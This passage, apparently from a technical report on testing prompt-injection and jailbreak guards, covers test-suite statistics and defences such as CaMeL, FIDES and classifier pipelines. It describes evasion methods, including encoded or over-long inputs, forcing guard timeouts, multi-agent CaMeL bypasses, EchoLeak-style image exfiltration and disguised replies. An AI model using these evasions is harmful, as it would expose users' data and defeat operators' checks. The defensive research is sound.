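None of these lists gives a miss rate for any language. "Tested" means only that the maker ran some tests.

The documentation is less uniform about encodings. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that the service doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or ciphertext, and that it checks each message without the earlier conversation. Microsoft says Prompt Shields recognises "encoding attacks", including ciphers and other character transformations, but doesn't specify which ones. Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words.

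Optional features can change these limits. Microsoft's Spotlighting, which is off by default, converts outside documents to Base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. This makes the documents at least a third longer, because Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, and Microsoft warns that large documents can then exceed the input limits. Operators who turn on Spotlighting need to rerun the length tests.

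Test tools automate running and scoring tests, but the operator still has to check what the tests cover. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the makers of an open-source testing tool, covers Model Armor's five filter types, three confidence levels and two enforcement modes. None of these settings specifies the length, position or language of an attack. Before relying on a pass from any tool, the operator should export the inputs it generated and count them by length, position, language, encoding and channel.

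### The cost of testing every combination

Suppose a company wants to test 8 input lengths, 5 positions for the instruction, 20 languages, 12 text representations (plain text, full-width letters, Base64 and so on) and 4 input channels, such as user messages, uploaded files, web pages and tool results. Each combination is a test cell, and there are

8 × 5 × 20 × 12 × 4 = 38,400

of them. If the company also wants to compare Model Armor's three confidence levels, it needs three times as many.

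One test per cell is far too few to estimate a miss rate. If a guard misses a share p of the attacks in a cell, it catches n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks tested, none missed | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
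| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. In the Gemini study, one of Google's probes missed none of 231 long attacks, but by this bound its true miss rate on such attacks could still be as high as 1.3%.

Testing every cell to the 1% level takes 38,400 × 300 = 11.52 million runs. The tester also needs harmless inputs to measure false alarms, and an equal number would double the total.

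The 11.52 million attack runs would take less than seven days at Model Armor's default quota of 1,200 requests a minute, so the number of requests isn't the hardest part. But at the LongGuard lengths, the guard would have to process about 94 billion words. The tester also needs 300 attacks that differ enough to count as independent. The same 300 can be used in every cell, but with 20 languages, speakers of those languages would have to check up to 6,000 versions.

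Even a test this large would produce some wrong results. If every cell had a true miss rate of exactly 1%, about 1,900 of the 38,400 would still pass with no misses by luck. A guard that missed only 0.1% of attacks in every cell would have at least one miss in about 10,000 cells, so a rule that required zero misses in every cell would reject this excellent guard.

### Pairwise designs

Software testers often reduce the number of cases with a pairwise design, in which every pair of values from two different factors appears together in at least one case. For example, Thai must appear with Base64, with the longest input and with tool results, but not necessarily with all three at once.

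The five factors here produce 876 such pairs. Each case covers 10 of them, one for each pair of factors. The minimum number of cases is the product of the two largest factors, 20 languages × 12 representations = 240, which is 0.6% of the full grid. Adding a factor with no more than 12 values usually adds few or no cases, so the method can check many settings with relatively few cases.

A pairwise design can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. In a 240-case design, each combination of language and representation appears exactly once, so it is tested at only one of the eight lengths. If a guard fails only on Turkish text in full-width letters in the longest inputs, the design has a one-in-eight chance of including that combination. Of the 7,184 possible three-way combinations across all the factors, 240 cases can cover at most 2,400. Covering all of them takes at least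 20 × 12 × 8 = 1,920 cases.

Guards could plausibly have such three-way faults. Turkish text may take more tokens than English, and full-width letters may take more still, so the two together could put a long document over a token limit that neither would exceed alone.

Pairwise testing also comes from ordinary software, where a faulty combination usually fails every time. A guard may miss only some of the attacks in a case, and if it misses 40% of them, it will still pass a single test 60% of the time. With 30 attacks in each of the 240 cases, a case with a 10% miss rate would show at least one miss about 96% of the time. That takes 7,200 runs, which is manageable.

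### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a suite has 20 languages with the same number of attacks in each. If the guard's recall falls by 40 points in one language and stays the same in the others, the overall figure falls by

40 / 20 = 2 points.

A release rule that allows a one-point fall in the total would catch this, but it would pass a 19-point fall in one language. Weighting languages by traffic makes a fall in a less-used language even harder to see. If 1% of users write in Turkish, a 40-point fall in Turkish lowers the weighted average by 0.4 points.

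An average score can hide a large loss on one dataset when scores on others improve. David and Fomin added an instruction that only asked the model to read the user's message carefully, then measured how well a probe separated attacks from harmless prompts. On a Llama model, the average AUROC over nine datasets fell by only 0.44 points, but on one dataset it fell from 83 to 63 while it rose on others.

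The remedy is to report results separately for each language, length, representation and channel, along with the number of tests behind each figure. But results from small groups are noisy. With 30 attacks per language, one extra miss lowers recall by 3.3 points, so the tester needs a way to tell a real drop from random variation.

### Paired tests and repeated runs

The most efficient way to find the cause of a loss of detection is to change one factor and keep everything else the same. The tester takes one short English request that the guard catches and makes a long version, a Turkish version and a version in another encoding. If only the long version gets through, length is the likely reason. Comparing unrelated requests would mix the effect of length with differences in how easy the requests are to detect. LinguaGuardBench keeps its actions and labels unchanged for the same purpose.

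Pairs can also show whether two factors together reduce recall by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose recall falls by 5 points when a request is in Turkish, by 30 when it is in a long document, and by 50 when both are true. The separate losses add up to 35, so combining the factors lowers recall by another 15 points. A suite that changes only one factor at a time can't measure that extra loss.

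Pairing also makes comparisons between two versions of a guard more sensitive. Suppose the old version catches 450 of 500 attacks and the new one catches 440. These invented results could arise in very different ways:

| | Caught only by the old version | Caught only by the new version | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Case B | 60 | 50 | −10 |

If neither version were better, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction. In Case A, all ten would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%, so the loss is probably real. In Case B, a difference of 10 or more would occur about 40% of the time. The 110 changed verdicts are still a warning, because the new version misses 60 attacks that the old one caught.

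Some of those changes may be noise, because language-model guards can give different verdicts on the same input. The tester can measure this variation by running the unchanged test several times. A loss no larger than the usual difference between those runs is not evidence of a fault.

But repeating tests doesn't replace trying new attacks. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran 410 tests of a coding agent with different combinations of defences. The tests covered only 41 tasks, each run twice under each of five configurations, and Singh and Srinivasa warn that repeated runs are not independent samples.

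A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each attack runs m times and the results of its runs have a correlation of ρ, N runs provide about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 30 attacks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.9, 300 runs are worth about 33. If the guard misses nothing, the upper bound on its miss rate is therefore about 9%, not 1%.

### Harmless counterparts and positive controls

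Every unsafe test needs a harmless counterpart in the same language, length, representation and channel. Without one, a guard that flags everything in Base64 will get a perfect score on Base64 attacks. The best counterparts also keep the unsafe test's topic and vocabulary, as in the training data for *HaloGuard 1.0*. For example, a request to break into an account and a request to secure one can share most of their words.

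In a small experiment, Singh and Srinivasa tested a rule that let an agent publish a report only if it matched the approved text exactly. The rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless counterparts, which differed from the approved text only in formatting. After the researchers normalised the formatting, the system accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. Four harmless and four attacking runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the harmless runs were enough to expose the formatting problem.

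An operator who compares only the number of successes can also miss a change in which harmless tasks the system refuses. In another of their tests, two configurations completed the same number of tasks but refused different harmless ones.

A positive control is a test that the guard should certainly flag, such as a short, plain English attack sent through the channel under test. If the guard catches the attack in a user message but not in a tool result, the tool result may never reach the guard. Without the control, the tester might mistake a faulty connection for the guard's inability to read long text or another language.

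The scoring program needs controls too. Singh and Srinivasa's scoring program missed three leaks of secret data in a set of 72 runs. They found the leaks because they had saved what the agent sent instead of relying on the defences' own logs. A tester can check for this weakness by giving the scoring program known leaks in every encoding the suite uses.

Test results need a separate category for errors. In an 80-run follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa left 12 runs unscored because a judge model had failed, and reported the other 68 as valid. Counting those 12 as blocked attacks would have made the defences look better. A release test should score an error by what the application does next, so an error is a miss if the application lets the input through.

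### Why a pass on known cases doesn't predict new ones

Developers improve a guard by fixing the failures they find with their regression suite. After enough rounds, the guard passes nearly every test, partly because the developers chose each change for its effect on those tests. The score rises even if the guard is no better at detecting anything outside the suite.

Test items can also get into the training data. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on open-source datasets, synthetic attacks and examples that had defeated earlier versions, so any public attack collection could overlap with its training data. In the Russian injection test of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, more than a quarter of the items overlapped with training data. A guard may recognise an item it was trained on but miss a new attack of the same type.

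Mislabelled items can make a guard's score too high or too low. HaloGuard's developers reviewed the harmful prompts that their guard seemed to have missed, and concluded that most were benchmark errors. They may be right, since translated and automatically labelled collections contain many doubtful items. But reviewing only the apparent misses can lower the reported miss rate and never raise it. A fair review would also include items labelled "safe" that the guard allowed, since some could be harmful, and would hide the guard's decisions from the reviewers.

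Tests also go out of date when the guard changes. Model Armor's injection filter accepted up to 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 from July 2025 and 65,536 from August 2026. A 3,000-token test that once checked how an application handled over-length text now checks ordinary detection. In June 2025, Google Cloud warned that exceeding the limit reduced accuracy without returning an error, so applications received no signal that it had happened. The newer "skipped" result provides that signal, but an old suite won't check whether the application uses it.

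A guard's behaviour can change even if its operator changes nothing. Google's Model Armor lets customers choose a numbered version of its filters or an alias called "Stable". In September 2026, Google made version 3 the Stable version in most regions, and every template that used the alias upgraded automatically. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats this as a separate category of risk, because an application can pass its tests and later get worse without any change to its own code. Choosing a numbered version only postpones the problem, because Google retires old versions.

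A fixed suite also can't adapt to the guard as attackers can. Meta warns that attackers may design attacks specifically to get past Prompt Guard. In the Gemini study, for example, the rolling-window probe did far worse once another model had reworded the attacks.

### Results on held-out datasets

Developers can better estimate how a guard will perform on new attacks by testing it on data they didn't use during development. But if they mix all their datasets and set aside a random tenth, the test items still have the same authors, subjects and formatting as the training items, so the guard can do well by recognising patterns specific to one dataset.

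Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids this. The developers train the guard on all datasets except one, test it on that one, and repeat until each has been the test set. David and Fomin used this method on 13 collections of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chats, with up to 2,000 prompts from each. They report that an earlier study by Fomin found AUROCs 8 to 16 points lower with this method than when training and test items came from the same datasets.

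That gap is large. If a guard's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86, it ranks 14% of attacks below a randomly chosen harmless prompt, up from 2%. The cause is uncertain. Fomin tested whether the classifiers relied on features that identified particular datasets, and found that this didn't explain the gap. A study by Wang and colleagues, which David and Fomin cite, found probes that scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and typical instruction patterns.

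For predicting how a guard will perform on a new source, adding different sources to the suite helps more than adding prompts from the same ones. Only nine of David and Fomin's 13 datasets contain attacks. With nine datasets, the Wilcoxon test, one of the tests they used, can't give a p-value below about 0.004, however many prompts each dataset contains, so they didn't base their claims on it.

Meta built the private benchmark on which the larger Prompt Guard 2 did so well from datasets it hadn't used in training, which is good practice. On AgentDojo, the simulated agent benchmark, Meta reports that the same guard prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The independent document tests by Liu and colleagues and by Biswas were far less favourable. Keeping test data out of training prevents one kind of error, but a private benchmark still can't represent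 every kind of document an operator has.

### A practical suite

The following design uses the 38,400-cell grid and keeps each release test to about 40,000 inputs. These sizes are examples that an operator should adjust to its own traffic and risks.

| Part | Contents | Inputs | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | Every confirmed miss and false alarm, each with its counterpart | Grows over time | After every change |
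| Rotating sample | 240 cells with 30 attacks and 30 harmless inputs in each | 14,400 | Before every release |
| Priority cells | 20 important cells with 628 attacks and 628 harmless inputs in each | 25,120 | Before every release |
| Private held-out set | New attacks and harmless documents from several separate sources | Depends on the sources | Before major releases and changes of guard |

At Model Armor's default quota, the rotating sample and priority cells would take about 33 minutes, though long documents could slow the process.

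**Past failures** make up the regression suite in the strict sense. For each one, the operator should save the whole original input, its channel and settings, and the exact version of the guard. A name such as "latest" isn't enough, because the model behind it can change. A failure blocks the release until someone has explained it. Since the developers have already fixed these cases, a pass shows only that the faults haven't returned.

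**Rotating sample.** The 240 cells form a pairwise design. Before each release, the tester moves every case to the next input length, with the longest moving to the shortest. The suite still covers every pair of values, and after eight releases it has tested every combination of language, representation and length. Other three-way combinations still have gaps, which the tester can reduce by also rotating positions and channels. Each language has 12 cells with 30 attacks each, so 360 source requests are enough to give it a different attack in every test. With 360 attacks, the tester can notice a sharp fall in detection in one language, but 30 are too few to establish a low miss rate in any one cell.

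**Priority cells.** These are the combinations that would cause the most harm or that customers use most. For the contract assistant, they might include long English and German files, with instructions in the middle, arriving through file search. To show with 95% confidence that a cell's miss rate is below 1%, the operator can choose among several rules:

| Attacks tested | Misses allowed | Chance that a guard with a 0.1% miss rate passes |
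|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% |

The larger test is equally strict about bad guards but less likely to reject a good one. Many of the guards described earlier would fail all three rules on long or obfuscated inputs, so an operator may have to accept a higher limit in those cells and use other protections. With a 10% limit, a guard could miss up to 21 of 300 attacks and still pass. The rule for each cell should also include a maximum false-positive rate and a paired comparison with the current version, so that a guard can't get steadily worse while staying within a generous limit.

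People who don't develop the guard should write or collect the items in the **private held-out set**, and the developers should see only summary results. Leave-one-dataset-out tests show why the sources of these items should be kept out of training entirely. Once developers have studied a failed item, it should move to the past failures and a new item should replace it. Red-teamers should also attack the new version for a fixed amount of time and adapt to its responses, because stored tests can't adapt.

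The operator should set all of these limits before seeing the results, and a good average must not make up for a failed cell. If the provider can update the guard automatically, the operator should also run the past failures and a small sample every day. The release record should give the number of tests, misses and false alarms for each tested cell, with the upper bound on its miss rate, and mark every other cell as untested.

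## What limits the harm when a guard misses an instruction?

A regression suite covers only a small part of the possible attacks, so operators should expect their guards to miss some. Several measures limit the damage without having to recognise the instruction:

| Measure | Attack families it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on only text the guard has inspected | Long inputs, if the instruction is outside the guard's window; encoded or foreign text, if the model gets the decoded or translated copy | Missing or altered content |
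| Separate instructions from data | All three, if the instruction comes from outside data | Tasks whose next step depends on that data |
| Restrict tools | All three, but only by limiting what an obeyed instruction can do | Tasks that need the missing permission |
| Require approval | All three, if the user can see and understand the real action | Users' time and unattended work |

### Passing on only inspected text

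The application can build the model's context only from text that the guard has scored. This keeps out anything the guard truncated, skipped or never received, such as the unchecked file in the contract example.

Giving the model only the text the guard has read doesn't help with dilution, and it can make the assistant much less useful. If the guard truncates a 3,000-token contract at 512 tokens, the model sees only 17% of it. Scoring the contract in pieces lets the model see the rest, but adds guard calls and false alarms.

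The model also has to receive the exact text the guard scored, even if that text is a decoded or translated copy with errors.

Red Hat describes a stricter version called Type-Directed Privilege Separation. An unprivileged agent reads the risky text and turns it into structured values, such as a date or an amount, with no free text. A privileged agent sees only those values. This greatly reduces prompt injection in benchmarks, but developers have to design it for each application, and the privileged agent can fail at tasks that need context the values leave out.

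### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this separation to a general agent. It uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a plan as a program in restricted Python. It never receives the contents of files, emails or web pages. The quarantined model reads those contents but has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results as variables.

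Suppose a user asks the contract assistant to find a renewal date and email it to Dana. The plan might be:

```
contract = find_file("Acme contract")
date = ask_quarantined("What is the renewal date?", contract)
send_email(to="dana@example.com", body=date)
```

An instruction in the contract to forward the file elsewhere can't add a fourth step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the contract. This holds however long the contract is and whatever language or encoding the instruction uses.

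The line could still make the quarantined model return a false date. If the plan also took Dana's address from the file, the line could change where the email goes. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for checking CaMeL's plans before they run, CaMeL's security policies are Python functions that the interpreter evaluates at each tool call.

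When a program combines two values, the result has to carry the restrictions of both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule for FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the permitted readers of any text derived from both are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The possible writers of the result are instead the union of both documents' writers, because anyone who could edit either document could have influenced it. A policy can then block an email to anyone outside the permitted readers, or block a payment if an untrusted writer could have changed the account number.

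### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

Singh and Srinivasa cite CaMeL's published result on AgentDojo, the simulated agent benchmark. It completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent.

The cost was much higher in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times per task with each of two models. The last column counts only attacked runs that finished.

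| CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| On | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

Separating the models stopped nearly all of these attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never include. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but lowered task completion by about 30 points. The policies might help more against an attacker who targeted the data rather than the plan.

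Two of the five successes came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, which defeated the separation.

Banking is also a hard case for these designs. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the agent must see a tool's result before it can choose the next step. Only 5% of the office tasks are data-dependent. The banking completion rates are also imprecise because there are only 16 banking tasks.

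To reduce the number of tasks lost, FIDES hides a tool result from the planning model only when the result is less trusted than what the model has already seen. It can also show the model a restricted answer, such as yes or no. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so one chosen from eight carries at most three. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The AgentDojo tests did not include these restricted answers. The table shows the tasks GPT-4o completed without any attacks.

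| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than an ordinary agent under the same policies in every area except travel, where many tools could safely run on untrusted data. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Completion rates under attack are harder to interpret, because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the task needs. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the injection replaces the bill the user wants to pay.

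Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies, but found no real successes against any of their agents with policies. However, they labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Real operators don't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and trusting the wrong one would let an attack through.

### Later criticism of CaMeL

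Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. When a secret determines whether a step runs, CaMeL marks the variables that the step changes as secret only if the step runs. If the program skips the step, a variable's unchanged value can reveal the secret while CaMeL still treats it as public. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks secrets. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so enough attempts can reveal all of it.

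Their alternative has a machine-checked proof that rules out this class of error in the interpreter. An agent built on it completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completes more tasks than CaMeL partly because its plan can approve the use of a particular untrusted value before the agent reads any outside data. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of a payment file that the user had told the agent to follow. Tracking the data's origin can't distinguish a false bill from a real one if the user has authorised payment from that file.

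CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first read a database, the second summarised the results and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The second agent included the summary in its request to the third, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database therefore made the third agent send the data to an outsider as well.

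On the researchers' multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, so this failure was rare. The rate fell to zero when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The agents completed somewhat fewer tasks with separate channels, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

### Restricting what tools can do

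Red Hat recommends that no agent combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to change something or send data out. The contract assistant has all three. Its operator could remove the email tool from any session that reads outside files, but then the assistant couldn't email a summary of a supplier's contract.

A less restrictive rule allows every read but blocks email once untrusted text and sensitive data are both in the agent's context. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), this rule stopped all five attacks and let all five harmless runs finish. With only a warning in the prompt, all five attacks succeeded. Because the test used just five attacks, the true attack success rate under the rule could still be as high as 45%.

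Rules can also limit the arguments of each tool call. Singh and Srinivasa cite results for Progent, which enforces such rules and reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

Their experiments show why a list of approved destinations isn't enough. A sandbox without network access prevented all observed harm, but only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because uploads failed. The researchers then let a separate program deliver requests to an approved service. This fixed the uploads but also allowed attacks that sent a secret to the same service. Checking the requests for whole lines from sensitive files kept all the harmless uploads working, but two attacks avoided detection by sending only part of a line.

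EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, had a similar cause. An outsider's email could contain an instruction that Microsoft's injection filter missed, and Copilot could read the user's internal files. The data could leak only because images from approved domains were allowed to load automatically, and an image's address could carry the stolen data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

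### Asking the user first

An application can ask for approval before a payment, an outgoing email or a deletion. Costa and colleagues warn that these requests can lead to confirmation fatigue and expose users to social engineering. If an employee gets 40 approval requests a day and one in 2,000 comes from an attack, the employee would see an attack about once every 50 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless actions.

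Asking the user only when a policy would otherwise block the action reduces the number of approval prompts, and could allow some of the tasks that CaMeL's policies prevent. The approval prompt should show the actual recipient, amount and attachments from the tool call, because a planted instruction could affect the model's description of the action. If the message is encoded or in a language the user can't read, the user has to judge it by its destination and the source of the data. An agent that works overnight has to wait until someone answers.

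### Checking replies and whole exchanges

CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's instructions as trusted, so they don't stop a user who disguises a harmful request. An output guard, which checks the model's reply, may block the harmful reply because the model often decodes what the input guard couldn't read. If the model answers in plain text, the output guard doesn't have to repeat the slow decoding that the theorem on input filters relies on. The reply is also usually much shorter than a long input, so it contains less harmless text to dilute the evidence of harm.

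An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its reply. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, the user gets the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The reply looks harmless alone, but an exchange classifier also receives the prompt that explains the substitution. Such disguises can make the model less capable. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

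Scoring a reply while the model is writing it complicates training, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. For the probe in their latest system, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't stop a reply. They then weight the training error at each position t by

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_k/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score and τ is 1. If one position scores −3 and another scores 3, the first gets about 0.2% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm on a harmless exchange gets a large one.

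The table compares four of Anthropic's systems. The last one runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and then combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious failures per 100,000 red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
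| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original 2025 system increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. It reports that the latest system adds about 1% to computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05% (500 queries per million), an 87% drop. The drop is only about a third when compared with a more recent version of the older pair of classifiers, which has a refusal rate of 0.073% in the paper's table.

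The evidence that the latest system uses less computing power is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. Red-teamers found one serious failure in about 198,000 queries to it. Even if those queries were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 2.4 failures per 100,000, which is above the older pair's measured rate. These classifiers are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results provide little evidence about injected instructions. The researchers cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with classifiers, so that comparison did not test very long inputs.

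Checking the reply is too late if a tool has already acted. If the contract assistant emails a file to an outsider and then writes an ordinary summary, the output guard checks only the harmless summary. The application therefore has to check each consequential tool call before running it. Checks on text can also come late. Anthropic sometimes blocks a reply after part of it has been sent. OpenAI sometimes runs a slower safety check asynchronously to avoid delays, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips. An asynchronous check can alert staff, but it can't prevent an action that finishes before the check does.

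### When the guard returns no verdict

A guard can time out, exceed its input limit or return an answer that the application can't interpret. Oblakov and colleagues graded each guard only on items for which it gave a usable verdict, but a live application must also handle the rest. It can fail open, letting the input through, or fail closed, blocking it.

If the guard gives no verdict on a share e of inputs and misses a share m of the attacks it does score, the overall miss rates are

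fail open: e + (1 − e)m
fail closed: (1 − e)m.

With e at 2% and m at 10%, failing open misses 11.8% of attacks and failing closed misses 9.8%. Failing closed blocks 2% of harmless inputs in addition to the usual false alarms. These figures assume that failures happen at random. An attacker who can make the guard time out raises e to 100% for that attack, so failing open lets it through every time. If the application fails closed, the same attacker may be able to block other users by overloading the guard.

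Whether a system should fail open or fail closed depends on what the model can do next. A chatbot that answers questions about public opening hours can reasonably fail open, but an agent about to send a confidential file should fail closed. The contract assistant could take a middle option and answer from text the guard has already checked, with its email tool turned off.

Another option is to send the request to a model that can do less harm. Anthropic does this with flagged requests, though not specifically with missing verdicts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This makes false alarms less disruptive, which matters because Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to flag some requests that were probably harmless, according to *Redeploying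 Fable 5*.

Failing closed, which here means blocking text the guard can't read, affects some users much more than others. If the guard doesn't support Amharic, a rule that blocks every unsupported language would shut out all Amharic speakers. Removing the model's access to tools, or asking a person to review the request, lets these users keep part of the service.
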